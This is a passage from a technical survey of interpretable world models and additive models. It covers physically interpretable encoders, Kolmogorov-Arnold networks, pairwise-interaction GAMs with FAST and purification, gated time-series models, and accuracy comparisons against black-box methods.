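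*Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) explains that this kind of mixing is normal. Deep networks tend to spread each feature over several internal variables, so those variables usually do not correspond to quantities like position or velocity. The paper adds that this weakens safety proofs, because a guarantee about an internal code is not a guarantee about the physical world. A sum of curves is easy to bound, but a bound on z1 does not show whether the car will hit a wall.

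Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, trained encoders to output named physical quantities. Their model, PIWM, has three parts:

1. An encoder estimates physical variables, such as position and angle, from an image.
2. A dynamics model takes two consecutive estimates and the action, and predicts the next state. Its equations have a fixed form taken from physics, with between 4 and 10 unknown constants, such as a mass or a length, to learn from the data.
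3. A decoder turns predicted states back into images.

The researchers labelled each image with an approximate state so that the encoder's variables would take on the intended meanings. They simulated imprecise sensors by shifting the true value at random and drawing 50 samples from an interval around the shifted value. At the highest noise level, the interval was 10 per cent as wide as the variable's range, and its centre could be wrong by up to 5 per cent of the range.

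Mao and colleagues tested PIWM on balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and driving a small racing car, with 60,000 recorded trajectories for each. They compared encoders that estimate the state directly from the image with two-stage encoders that first compress the image into a code and then estimate the state from that code. Some versions rounded the code to the nearest of 512 learned patterns. The two-stage version with rounding was usually the most accurate at estimating the current state. For the racing car, its average squared error was 0.03 with exact labels and 0.06 at the highest noise level, where the other three versions had errors between 0.16 and 0.22. For the spacecraft, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.12, against 0.15 to 0.21 for the others. Another version did better only at the middle noise level on the spacecraft. These errors were measured against the noisy labels,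 so part of the increase may come from the labels themselves.

In 30-step rollouts for the racing car, PIWM predicted the state better than two standard sequence networks, whose errors grew quickly. It also recovered the physical constants of the cart and the spacecraft with small errors. The racing car's true constants were unknown, and the equations for it were only approximate.

These results show that an encoder can learn variables with known meanings if someone supplies even rough labels. The simulated label errors were random and centred on the true value, so they would tend to average out over many images. A badly calibrated sensor makes the same error every time, and an encoder trained on its readings would learn that error. The researchers also supplied the equations for the dynamics, including any interactions, as an analyst does with v·cos(θ), rather than learning additive curves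 from data. A GAM placed behind such an encoder would have readable curves, but its users would still need to check the unreadable network that produces its inputs.

### Stacked layers of curves

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) learns its intermediate variables as sums of curves. Each layer is the same kind of grid that an additive dynamics model uses. If a layer receives the values x1 to xn, its output number j is

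φj1(x1) + φj2(x2) + … + φjn(xn)

where every φ is a learned one-variable function, typically a spline. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A KAN with one layer is a set of GAMs with identity links. A GAM with a learned link function amounts to a KAN with two layers and a single number between them.

Two layers are already enough to represent an interaction that defeats every link:

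v·cos(θ) = ¼(v + cos(θ))² − ¼(v − cos(θ))²

The first layer computes v + cos(θ) and v − cos(θ), each of which is a sum of curves. The second layer squares and scales them, then adds the results with opposite signs. The theorem behind the name, which Kolmogorov published in 1957, shows that two such layers can represent any continuous function on a bounded range. With d inputs, 2d + 1 outer curves are enough, each applied to a sum of d inner curves. For two inputs, that is five outer and ten inner curves. The curves need not be smooth, and they may be far too jagged to learn or read. Practical KANs use smooth curves and often more layers.

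Every part of a KAN can be plotted, but the plots no longer show what each input does. In the example, speed enters through two identical rising lines. Neither line shows that going faster reduces the eastward speed at 120°. To find this, the auditor has to work out how strongly each outer curve responds at the current values of both inputs and combine the results. With dozens of intermediate sums, nobody could do this by eye. Correcting a curve is also harder, because editing one of the speed lines changes the prediction by different amounts at different headings. Because an input's effect depends on the other inputs, Cruz and colleagues had to fix the others before plotting the effect of position in their Silverbox model. A pairwise term, by contrast, shows the interaction of two named inputs in one plot.

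KANs may still be worth using for their accuracy with little data. *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary networks of similar size on 27 equations from physics. With 1,000 training samples, the best KANs had an average error of 0.060 and the best ordinary networks 0.127. With 50 samples the gap was smaller, at 0.163 against 0.200. When trained as controllers on simple tasks, including Mountain Car, KANs reached similar performance with about 40 per cent fewer samples. The advantage mostly disappeared by the end of training, when it averaged 7.5 per cent. The earlier comparisons reviewed in the paper had mixed results, and in one of them ordinary networks with learnable activation functions did better with only a few hundred samples. The physics equations are smooth and have few inputs, which suits KANs, and the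 control experiments tested policies, not models of how the state changes.

### KAN-Dreamer

*KAN-Dreamer* (Shi and Luan, December 2025) puts KANs into a full world-model system. It builds on DreamerV3, which learns a world model from images and then trains a policy on imagined rollouts. In DreamerV3, a recurrent network carries a memory from step to step and predicts how the internal state changes. Other networks encode and decode images, predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, choose actions, and estimate long-term reward.

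Shi and Luan replaced these other networks one group at a time. They tried KANs with splines and a faster variant, FastKAN, that builds its curves from bell-shaped bumps. They gave every version about 10.5 million parameters and trained it, using only images, to make a simulated two-legged figure walk. A score of 900 counted as success.

| Replaced part | Replacement | Final score | Steps to reach 900 |
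|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 977 | 250,000 |
| Image encoder and decoder | KAN | 940 | 930,000 |
| Image encoder and decoder | FastKAN | 950 | 750,000 |
| Reward and continuation predictors | KAN | 965 | 250,000 |
| Reward and continuation predictors | FastKAN | 951 | 220,000 |
| Policy and long-term reward estimate | KAN | 957 | 900,000 |
| Policy and long-term reward estimate | FastKAN | 964 | 520,000 |

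All versions eventually learned to walk, but only the new reward and continuation predictors learned about as fast as the original. The KAN image networks did badly because they flattened each picture into a list of pixels, which discards the information about which pixels are neighbours. The final scores differ only slightly, and without repeated runs to show the normal variation, they are weak evidence for ranking the versions.

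Shi and Luan left the recurrent network unchanged in every version because no KAN design had yet proved able to replace it without making training unstable. KAN-Dreamer therefore does not test whether stacked curves can predict how a state changes, or whether the learned curves are readable. Shi and Luan leave interpreting the curves to future work, and expect difficulty even with the reward. DreamerV3 predicts the reward by assigning probabilities to a set of ranges, so extracting a formula for it would probably mean returning to direct prediction, which may make training less stable. The inputs to the curves are also DreamerV3's internal variables, which have no physical names.

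## How are interactions added back?

When no change of scale or variables removes an interaction, the analyst can give it a term of its own. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added functions of two inputs to the usual sum of curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + … + fd(xd) + f12(x1, x2) + f13(x1, x3) + …

The result is the GA2M, the kind of model that Caruana and colleagues later fitted to the pneumonia data. It normally includes terms for only some of the possible pairs of inputs. A person can still plot every term because none has more than two inputs.

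### Reading a heat map

A pairwise term is usually plotted as a heat map. Each axis shows one input, and the colour at each point shows how much the term adds to the prediction.

Mountain Car's left-hand wall, which no sum of curves can represent, shows up clearly on a heat map of position against velocity. If the model predicts the next velocity, the map is blank across the open valley and has a coloured wedge in the corner where the car is close to the wall and moving left. Where the curves alone would send a coasting car through the wall at a speed of about 0.048, the map adds 0.048 in the opposite direction, so the predicted car stops.

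The map still makes mistakes at the edge of the wedge. A car that coasts left at 0.0524 from position −1.15 just reaches the wall and stops. If it accelerates right instead, it falls short of the wall and keeps moving at 0.049. The map gives both cases the same colour because it doesn't depend on the action. An exact model would need a three-way term in position, velocity and action.

Heat maps also have more space without data than curves do. *Rethinking GA2Ms* draws a white dot on the map for every record, which shows how much of the map is empty. In a model of professional footballers, the map for height and release clause (the fee that frees a player from a contract) had pronounced peaks and dips where there were no players.

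### Choosing the pairs with FAST

Twelve inputs form 66 pairs, and 5,000 inputs form about 12.5 million. Fitting a full pairwise term for each would take too long, so Lou and colleagues devised a quick way to rank them, called FAST:

1. Fit the best model that has only curves, and subtract its predictions from the outcomes. The remainders are called residuals.
2. Take a pair of inputs and cut the range of each in two, which divides the heat map into four quadrants. Predict each residual by the average residual in its quadrant.
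3. Try every combination of cuts and keep the one with the smallest squared error. This error is the pair's score.
4. Score every other pair in the same way, and rank them.
5. Add the best pair to the model as a full pairwise term, refit everything, and start again. Stop when accuracy no longer improves.

Refitting after each added pair is slow, so for large datasets Lou and colleagues rank the pairs once, keep the curves fixed, and fit terms for the top pairs to the residuals. They choose the number of top pairs according to the available computing power.

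The product xy, with x and y uniform between 0 and 1, shows why four quadrants are often enough. The best sum of a curve in x and a curve in y leaves a residual of (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2). Cutting only x does not reduce the error, because the residuals average zero on each side. Cutting both inputs at 1/2 gives quadrants with average residuals of 1/16 or −1/16, and adding these averages to the prediction removes 56 per cent of the remaining squared error. If the two inputs did not interact, all four averages would be close to zero.

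FAST is quick because it sorts each input into a few bins and keeps running totals of the residuals. It computes the total for one quadrant and gets the other three by subtraction, without rereading the records. On an artificial problem with ten inputs and 10,000 records, it ranked all the pairs in under a second, after about ten seconds of fitting the curves. The most accurate rival method took almost a week. FAST ranked ten of the 11 interacting pairs at the top of its list, but placed a pair that doesn't interact above the last one. With 100 inputs, it needed about a million records to do reasonably well.

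On ten real datasets, GA2Ms built with FAST had errors that were on average 16 per cent lower than those of plain GAMs for numerical outcomes and 19 per cent lower for classification. Random forests did only slightly better, with reductions of 17 and 21 per cent. The hardest test of FAST's ranking was a dataset with 5,000 inputs, where a plain GAM misclassified 3.95 per cent of cases. Adding 1,000 random pairs lowered this to 3.53 per cent, and adding FAST's top 1,000 lowered it to 2.91 per cent, but the difference between these two results is about as large as the variation between runs.

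Correlated inputs can make FAST flag false interactions. If x1 interacts with x2, and x6 closely follows x1, then x6 also seems to interact with x2. When Lou and colleagues tested this with a correlation of 0.95, FAST flagged the false pair, but the pair's weight shrank quickly once they trained the full terms together.

Rare interactions are a bigger problem for a world model, because FAST scores a pair by its squared error over all the records. An interaction like the one at the wall, which has a size of 0.048, adds less to this error if it affects one record in 1,000 than an interaction of 0.002 that affects every record. If the recorded drivers seldom hit the wall, FAST may rank the pair that stops the car below a pair with little effect.

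### Purifying the terms

A GA2M raises a problem that a plain GAM mostly avoids: the same model can have very different graphs. These three versions of xy make identical predictions:

| Constant | Curve for x | Curve for y | Heat map | Heat map is highest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | xy | (1, 1) |
| −1 | x | y | (1 − x)(1 − y) | (0, 0) |
| −1/4 | x/2 | y/2 | (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

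An auditor who saw the first version would conclude that neither input has an effect of its own. In the second, both have strong effects, and the interaction is greatest at the opposite corner. Shifting each term to average zero over the data does not remove this ambiguity, because whole curves can still move between a heat map and the graphs of its inputs.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a rule that allows only one version. A heat map may contain only what curves cannot express, so every row and every column of it must average zero. This is the functional ANOVA split, and for xy it gives the third version in the table. Their algorithm, called purification, converts any model made of steps, such as an EBM, into this form:

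1. Find the average of each row of the heat map, weighted by how much data each cell contains. Subtract it from the row and add it to the curve of the input that labels the rows.
2. Do the same for each column, adding its average to the other input's curve.
3. Repeat until all the averages are zero. If the data are uneven, correcting the columns can disturb the rows.
4. Move the average of each curve into the constant.

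If the model has three-way terms, the algorithm first moves their averages into the heat maps. Every step adds to one term exactly what it subtracts from another, so the predictions never change.

Suppose a machine stops only if two sensors both trip, and all four combinations of readings are equally common. The heat map has a 1 in one cell and 0 in the others:

| | Sensor B off | Sensor B on |
|---|---|---|
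| Sensor A off | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor A on | 0 | 1 |

The rows average 0 and 1/2. Subtracting these leaves 0 and 0 in the top row and −1/2 and 1/2 in the bottom row. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4, and subtracting these leaves the pure interaction:

| | Sensor B off | Sensor B on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A off | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Sensor A on | −1/4 | 1/4 |

Each sensor's curve now rises by 1/2 when the sensor trips. For a machine that stops if either sensor trips, the curves are the same and the heat map has the opposite signs.

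One pass is enough if the data are evenly spread. Lengerich and colleagues proved that otherwise the amount left to move at least halves at every step.

Purification made a clear difference on real data. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the original heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, but the purified map did not. Purification matters less when the curves are fitted before the heat maps, as in FAST, but it is still needed. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Some curves also became more jagged, because noise hidden in the heat maps moved into the curves.

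The purified graphs still depend on the data used for the weights, just as the best additive fit to xy depends on the range of its inputs. A planner may visit different states than the recorded drivers did, so an auditor who weights the cells by the planner's states will see different curves for the same model. The auditor needs to know which weights the analyst used.

### How much there is to read

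A world model with ten state variables and two actions has 12 inputs and 10 predicted variables. The number of possible graphs is:

| Terms | For each predicted variable | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | 12 | 120 |
| Heat maps | 66 | 660 |
| Three-way terms | 220 | 2,200 |

A three-way term doesn't fit on one plot. If each term were shown as ten heat maps, with the third input fixed at a different value in each, an auditor would have 22,000 heat maps to examine. *Rethinking GA2Ms* leaves three-way terms out because they required too much computation and brought no significant gain in early trials.

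Default software settings can produce many heat maps. According to *BAM*, the InterpretML package for EBMs adds five times as many pairs as inputs by default. With 12 inputs, that is 60 of the 66 possible pairs, or 600 heat maps for the whole world model.

Many neural GA2Ms reduce the number of heat maps with rules about which terms may enter. *GAMI-Net* (2020) uses a sparsity rule, which keeps only the most important curves and heat maps, and a heredity rule, which admits a pair only if its inputs already have curves. The strict form of heredity requires curves for both inputs, while the weak form, which *GAMI-Net* uses, requires only one. If four of the 12 inputs have curves for each predicted variable, the strict form allows at most 6 pairs per variable and 60 heat maps in total, and the weak form allows at most 38 pairs and 380 heat maps. In the training procedure described in *Interpretable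 Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023), the program fits the curves, uses heredity to choose candidate pairs, fits those pairs to the residuals and prunes the unimportant ones. A further penalty discourages overlap between a heat map and the curves of its inputs during training, which has roughly the same effect as purification afterwards.

Heredity can exclude the most important interaction. For the parking car, the curves for speed and steering are both flat, so the sparsity rule deletes them. Either form of heredity then excludes the interaction between speed and steering, and the model would predict that the car never turns.

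Kishimoto and colleagues use a fixed budget of curves, which can also include heat maps for pairs of inputs. Neural models with a term for every pair ran out of memory above about 100 inputs on their hardware. With a budget of 500 curves and 500 heat maps, the same designs handled much larger problems.

*BAM*, which restricts its shape functions to compact formulas, allows each map only one smooth peak or valley. On bicycle rental data with 13 inputs, a model with 15 such maps had a typical error of 66 rentals, compared with 100 for a plain EBM and 49 for an EBM with the default number of pairs. But on Californian house prices, *BAM* was less accurate than the plain EBM.

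### One curve for each situation

Some designs allow interactions without drawing a heat map for each pair. The simplest divides the input space into regions and uses separate curves in each. A model of a car could have one steering curve for driving forwards and another for reversing. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a black-box model to find regions where interactions are weak, and fits curves to the data rather than to the black box's predictions. Each graph is as simple as a GAM's, but an auditor has to read more of them and check where the regions' boundaries lie.

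Wang (2025), in *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models*, gives each input two curves. The model multiplies one set together and adds up the other:

y = m1(x1) × m2(x2) × … × md(xd) + a1(x1) + a2(x2) + … + ad(xd)

This form suits the electric car's power use because the product covers force and speed, and the sum covers the heater. A world model with 12 inputs and 10 predicted variables would need 240 curves and no heat maps. However, the form includes only one product. If the heater's power were a voltage times a current, the formula would contain two separate products and the model could not match it exactly.

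Every curve can be plotted, but the effect of an input depends on the others. With the rest held fixed, the contribution of input x is

α × m(x) + a(x)

where α is the product of the other inputs' m values. For the car's speed, α is the force, so power rises steeply with speed on a climb and falls with speed when the motor brakes the car. Wang draws ten versions of each curve, with α spaced evenly between its lowest and highest values. These show how much the effect can vary, but to find out which version applies, the reader has to calculate α from all the other inputs. Wang describes this as "only semi-global interpretability".

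The curves also need a rule to make them unique, because doubling one factor and halving another leaves the product unchanged. Wang divides each factor by its value at zero, which doesn't work if that value is zero. Training can be difficult with many inputs because the product can become very small. For example, the product of 12 factors that all equal 0.5 is about 0.0002. Wang multiplies the product by a large constant to keep it from getting too small.

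In tests on house prices and river pollution, the model had lower errors than three neural GAMs but higher errors than an unrestricted network. The models differed little in predicting strokes. Wang did not compare the model with GA2Ms, so the tests do not show whether one large product is better than a few chosen pairs.

### A curve with a band

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) gives each input several curves, called experts. A gate uses all the inputs to compute a weight for each expert, and the weights for one input add up to 1. That input's contribution is the weighted average of its experts, and the prediction is the sum of the contributions.

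Two experts are enough to make the parking car turn correctly. One can output 2 × steering and the other −2 × steering. At full speed forwards, the gate gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the contribution is 1.5 × steering − 0.5 × steering, or the steering angle. At full speed in reverse, the gate swaps the weights, so the contribution changes sign. At rest, the weights are equal, so the contribution is zero. Xiong and colleagues proved that, with enough experts, this method can approximate any GA2M as closely as required.

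During training, a penalty λ discourages an input's experts from disagreeing. If they all agree, the gate makes no difference and the model is a plain GAM. To measure how close the model is to that point, the researchers calculate how much of the variance in each input's contribution depends on that input alone, and average this share over the inputs. A score of 1 means that the model is additive. On Californian house prices, the results were:

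| Penalty λ | Additivity score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.582 |

The first part of the move towards additivity barely increased the error, and most of the increase came at the end. For comparison, a plain EBM had an error of 0.559, and an EBM with pairwise terms had an error of 0.492.

Each input has one plot, which shows a band from its lowest expert to its highest. The contribution is a weighted average of the experts, so it always stays within the band, even for combinations of inputs that were not in the data. But the band may be wider than the contribution's actual range. In the parking example, the band runs from −2 to 2 times the steering angle, while the contribution varies only between −1 and 1 times the angle. On the house prices with a small penalty of 0.1, the actual contributions spanned 95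 per cent of the band on average.

Xiong and colleagues count 12 plots for a model with 12 inputs, compared with 78 for a full GA2M, but their count leaves out the gate. The steering plot shows that steering can have a large effect, but not that the effect changes direction when the car is reversing. To see that, an auditor has to study how the gate responds to speed. The researchers can plot this response for one pair of inputs at a time by removing the influence of the others, but this brings back some of the heat maps that the design was meant to avoid.

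### Additivity as a training penalty

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, starts with an ordinary neural network, in which all the inputs can interact, and penalises interactions during training. The penalty is a version of the four-point test. The program takes two records, r and s, swaps their values for one input, and computes

Q = f(r) − f(r after the swap) − f(s after the swap) + f(s)

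Here f is the network's prediction. Training minimises the average squared prediction error plus λ times the average of Q².

Measuring interactions with derivatives would not work here, because networks of standard ReLU units consist of flat pieces joined at creases. For example, the slope of the unit max(0, x + y) in x doesn't depend on y on either side of the crease, so a test at a single point finds no interaction. But if x moves from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1 when y is 0 and stays the same when y is −1. Comparing these four points gives an interaction of 1 because they lie on both sides of the crease.

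On Californian house prices, a small penalty of 0.1 removed 91 per cent of the interaction, measured by the average of Q², and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all the interaction raised the error to 0.470. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, moderate penalties reduced both the interaction and the error in all ten repetitions, which suggests some of the interactions in the unpenalised network were noise.

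The penalty is meant to keep the model readable, so tuning it for accuracy alone defeats its purpose. Di Cecco tuned it this way with an automatic search on the house prices and got a penalty of about 0.06, which left the network far from additive. It is better to decide first how much interaction the auditor can accept.

The program can also track Q for each input during training. Latitude and longitude had the strongest interactions before the penalty took effect, but these then shrank by a factor of more than 1,000. The average number of occupants per home had the weakest interactions, but these shrank only sixfold and ended up among the strongest. Across 20 training runs on four datasets, the initial and final rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25. This low correlation is a reason to be cautious about choosing pairs by how strongly an unrestricted model uses them. *Selecting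 Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) takes this approach, using a large pretrained model to choose the interactions for a GAM. Di Cecco's evidence comes from small networks and concerns single inputs rather than pairs, so it does not show that the approach fails.

An auditor reads a penalised network by varying one input, holding the others at their averages and plotting the output. In an unpenalised network, holding the others at different values can change the plot completely. As the interactions shrink, the plots for different settings converge on a single curve. They never match exactly, and Q² can be low on average even when there is a large interaction that affects few records. An analyst who needs exact additivity can cut the remaining connections between inputs and retrain briefly. On the house prices, this gave a squared error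 of 0.395, close to the 0.388 of a neural additive model trained from scratch.

Q measures interactions in the network, not in the system it models. The swapped points don't need recorded outcomes, so the penalty also applies to input combinations that nobody has observed. For example, even if the Mountain Car records contain no collisions, a swap can create a state in which the car is about to hit the wall. The network then lowers its penalty by predicting, as a plain GAM would, that the car will keep going.

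## How much accuracy does additivity cost in experiments?

An additive model's unavoidable error equals the variance of the interactions it leaves out. Analysts rarely know this variance in advance, but they can estimate it by fitting the same records with and without interactions and comparing the errors. Kuskova and colleagues did this for time series, and also asked whether the interactions a model finds are real.

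### Gated contributions

They started from NAVAR, in which the recent past of each variable makes one contribution to the forecast. Their gated version, G-NAVAR, multiplies each contribution by gates that depend on other variables:

xi at time t = bi + Σj [ fij(last K values of xj) × Πk gijk(last K values of xk) ] + noise

The variable xj is the source of the contribution. Each xk is a modulator, a variable that changes the strength of the source's effect. For example, nitrogen dioxide may add more ozone to the air on hot days, so temperature would modulate its contribution. Every gate is positive and averages 1 over the data. A gate of 1.5 makes the contribution 50% larger, and a gate of 0.5 halves it. If all the gates equal 1, the model is plain NAVAR.

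A positive gate can strengthen or weaken an effect but cannot reverse it. A single gated contribution therefore cannot represent the parking car, whose steering works the other way in reverse. Two contributions that gate each other can. With steering s and speed v between −1 and 1,

s × v = 4 + (s/2 − 1)(v + 2) + (v/2 − 1)(s + 2)

The formula is exact, but a person who read its two products separately would learn very little about how the car steers.

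### A test with strong interactions

Kuskova and colleagues first generated artificial data with known gates. Four variables varied independently, and the fifth, the target, was the sum of a straight-line effect, two gated contributions and random noise. The noise had a variance of 0.01, so no model could get an average squared error below that.

With 100,000 time steps, G-NAVAR had an error of 0.0102 on new data, averaged over five training runs. Plain NAVAR had an error of 0.1716, nearly 17 times as large. Increasing the data from 25,000 steps to 100,000 lowered NAVAR's error only from 0.173 to 0.172. Its error on the training data was about the same (0.170), so overfitting was not the problem.

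Functional ANOVA explains this. Suppose a contribution f averages zero and an independent gate g averages 1. Their product splits into

f × g = f + f × (g − 1)

An additive model can learn the first term but not the second, which is a pure interaction with variance Var f × Var g. More records improve the estimate of f, but they don't enable the model to represent the interaction. Plain NAVAR's error exceeded the noise by about 0.16, roughly the combined variance of the two interactions in the test.

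Plain NAVAR was also the smaller model, with 517 parameters against 2,065. Its size is unlikely to explain the gap, because the contributions without their gates were straight lines, which a small network can fit.

A separate comparison included two other models that allow interactions, a GA2M and a black-box neural network. Both had at least as many parameters as G-NAVAR. The average squared errors were:

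| Model | 25,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NAVAR | 0.173 | 0.172 |
| G-NAVAR | 0.0113 | 0.0106 |
| GA2M | 0.0115 | 0.0106 |
| Black-box network | 0.0114 | 0.0106 |

Structured models that could represent the interactions forecast as well as the black box. G-NAVAR's gates had no advantage over the GA2M's pairwise terms. The GA2M found the right interacting pairs in all 15 runs, and G-NAVAR found them in 12. Each interaction in the test joined only two variables, which suits a GA2M. But with two past values per variable, a term for two variables can have four inputs, which is too many to show in one heat map.

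Forecasting well was easier than learning the gates correctly. With 1,000 time steps, G-NAVAR did not identify both modulators in any of five runs. With 5,000 it identified both in four runs, and with 25,000 or more in all five. Even at 100,000 steps, when the forecasts were almost perfect, the measured error in the shape of one gate had fallen only from 0.31 to 0.27.

### Forecasts from real data

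The artificial test shows how much accuracy an additive model can lose when the interactions are strong. On real data the differences were much smaller, and the gates did not always improve accuracy.

Kuskova and colleagues used hourly records from four air-quality stations in Beijing to forecast ozone and coarse particles at each. G-NAVAR's error was 4 to 19 per cent lower than plain NAVAR's in six of the eight forecasts.

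The gates made forecasts of economic growth slightly worse on development indicators for 265 countries and regions, with an error of 1.26 against 1.19 without them. They improved only one in four forecasts of stock market volatility, and in the worst case for the gates, plain NAVAR's error was 7 per cent lower. The gates helped in seven of the 13 comparisons overall. When interactions are weak or absent, extra flexibility mostly gives a model more ways to fit noise.

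These figures may be too optimistic for planning, because none of the series records an agent's actions or contains anything like a car hitting a wall. A physical system with contacts or reversals may be closer to the artificial test than to the stock market.

### Is the modulator real?

Different sets of gates may fit the same records equally well, so a gate on nitrogen dioxide that rises with temperature does not by itself show that heat strengthens the gas's effect on ozone.

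Suppose temperature p and sunlight q, measured on a common scale, are equal in every record. A gate proportional to exp(0.3p) and a gate proportional to exp(0.3q) then produce the same forecasts for all the data. They disagree only when p and q differ, as on a hot, dark day with p = 1 and q = −1. Compared with a day when both are zero, the first gate makes the contribution 35 per cent larger and the second makes it 26 per cent smaller. More records in which p equals q cannot show which gate is right. This problem resembles concurvity, except that the ambiguity is between gates instead of curves.

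A second ambiguity can arise even when the inputs are independent. If temperature gates two contributions, an analyst can add a function of temperature alone to one and subtract it from the other without changing any forecast. Kuskova and colleagues therefore count temperature as a modulator of a source only if temperature and the source interact in the functional ANOVA sense.

They prove that the gates and the sources' functions are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them, under four conditions. No part of one source's contribution may be interchangeable with part of another's. The records must fill the space of inputs, so that any combination of values within the inputs' ranges can occur. The functions must be continuous, and no source's function may be zero over a whole interval. A second result allows several sources to share a modulator, but it excludes models,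 such as the formula for the parking car, in which a source also gates another source's contribution.

The researchers used artificial data with 25,000 time steps to test what happens as these conditions fail. They gradually raised the correlation between the two modulators and trained ten models at each level. Results were erratic at intermediate correlations, and none of the models found the right modulators at correlations of 0.99 or 1.

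### Effective rank

An analyst can look for this problem before training anything. The first step is to compute the covariance matrix of the candidate modulators' recent values. Its eigenvalues, λ1 to λm, are the variances of the data along m perpendicular directions. The effective rank counts roughly how many of those directions the data occupy:

effective rank = (λ1 + … + λm)² / (λ1² + … + λm²)

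The effective rank is m if the data spread equally in every direction and 1 if they all lie along one line. For two variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so the effective rank is 2/(1 + ρ²). It falls from 2 with no correlation to 1.10 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.01 at 0.99.

In the artificial test, which used two modulators with two past values each, the maximum effective rank was 4. When the modulators were independent, the effective rank was 3.00, below the maximum because each variable's successive values resemble each other. It fell to 1.54 as the correlation between the modulators approached 1.

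A low effective rank is a reliable warning, but variables with a high one may still be closely related, because the formula measures only straight-line relationships. For example, if q always equals p², and p is equally likely to be positive or negative, the two have no correlation. On a common scale their effective rank is 2, even though every record lies on a single curve. The analyst should also rescale the variables first, because effective rank depends on their units. Without rescaling, two independent variables with variances of 1 and 100 have an effective rank of only 1.02.

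On the Beijing data, the effective rank was just above 4 in the ozone forecasts and about 3 or lower in the particle forecasts. In the ozone forecasts, temperature was the strongest modulator of nitrogen dioxide's effect at all four stations, as expected from textbook chemistry. In the particle forecasts, the researchers expected wind speed to be the strongest modulator, but it never was. These results fit the theory, but the stations are all in one city and have the same variables, so they are not independent tests.

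### A second random seed

For the other check, the analyst trains the model twice, with different random seeds for the starting weights, then compares the highest-ranked modulators from each run.

The stock-market data failed both checks. The effective rank was below 2 for every target, and two runs gave the same strongest modulator only 44 per cent of the time. Yet within each run the top modulator scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the next, so an auditor who saw only one run would have had no reason to doubt it.

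The development indicators failed only the second check. Their effective rank was 4.47, which suggested that the interactions could be recovered. But one run selected investment as the main modulator of the effect of natural-resource income on growth, and the other selected openness to trade. The fitted effects also changed direction between runs.

If two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree, because they share the same data, form of model and list of candidates. Both may choose the same substitute if the true modulator is missing from the list, or the same misleading pair if the true interaction involves three variables. It may not even be possible to tell from the data how many variables interact. For example, when x3 always equals x1, the three-way product x1x2x3 is identical to x1²x2. Runs can also agree by chance. With three candidates, as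 in the development data, two runs that chose at random would agree a third of the time.

If the effective rank is low, Kuskova and colleagues recommend dropping redundant candidates or adding independent ones, because longer training cannot help. An analyst who controls the system can also vary the two modulators separately and record what happens.

### GAMs and black boxes on tables of data

Most evidence on how additivity affects accuracy comes from static tables, in which each row is a separate case, such as a patient or a house. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) used 68,500 training runs to compare seven types of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), an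 earlier comparison on ten tables, also found that the best GAMs were about as accurate as models that allow interactions.

The size of a gap depends on whether it is measured as an absolute difference or a percentage. *GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), a smaller study by the same group as the 2025 comparison, reported that the errors of the best GAM and the best black box differed by at most 0.019 when predicting numbers. The largest difference was for bicycle rentals, where an EBM had an error of 0.060 and XGBoost, a black-box collection of decision trees, had 0.041. The EBM's error was 46 per cent higher.

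Bicycle rentals probably involve strong interactions, since the morning rush happens only on working days. EBMs and GAMI-Net, two of the most accurate models called GAMs in such comparisons, often include pairwise terms, so their good results are not evidence that a strictly additive model would do as well.

The review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* is much broader, covering 430 datasets from 143 papers. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27 per cent of the datasets, the GAM better on 19 per cent and the two equal on 9 per cent. They gave no clear verdict on the rest. When the reviewers analysed the reported errors directly, they found that neither method was consistently better.

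The networks in those papers were weak baselines, however. Among the datasets with enough detail, 70 per cent involved networks with a single hidden layer, and the median network had only 21 parameters beyond its input layer. The median dataset had seven inputs and 1,400 rows. The results also depended heavily on who ran the comparison. After the reviewers allowed for features such as dataset size, 76 to 97 per cent of the remaining variation was between papers rather than within them.

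*TabArena* (2025) is a better test of current models. It is a benchmark that uses Elo ratings, and its leaderboard changes as developers add methods. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 91 per cent of their comparisons, and a random forest with default settings scores 1,000 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), from November 2026, covers 99 methods on 38 classification tables and 13 regression tables, where the outcome is a number. In the table below, "shortfall" means how much lower, on average, the best method's error was on each dataset. The first three models in the table have tuned settings and combine several trained copies.

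| Model | Elo, classification | Shortfall | Elo, regression | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32% | 435 | 39% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22% | 1,150 | 16% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 19% | 1,515 | 11% |
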